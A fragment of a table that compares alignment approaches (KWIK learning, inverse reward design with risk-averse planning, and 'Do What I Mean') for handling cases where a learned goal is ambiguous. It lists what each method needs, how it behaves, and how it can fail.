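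| KWIK learning | A list of rules and some labelled cases | Asks, if rules on the list treat the variants differently | Too many questions, or false acceptance if the list leaves out the split | New rules, the old cases and a person to label new ones |
| Inverse reward design with risk-averse planning | The proxy reward and its training environment | Avoids a variant that might be bad, if its rewards can tell the variants apart | Needless detours, or false acceptance if its features merge the variants | Features that show the split, a sensible prior and a detailed record of the training environment |
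| Do What I Mean | A model of the user's intention | Predicts which variants the user would accept | A confident guess where the user has no view | Someone with the authority to decide |
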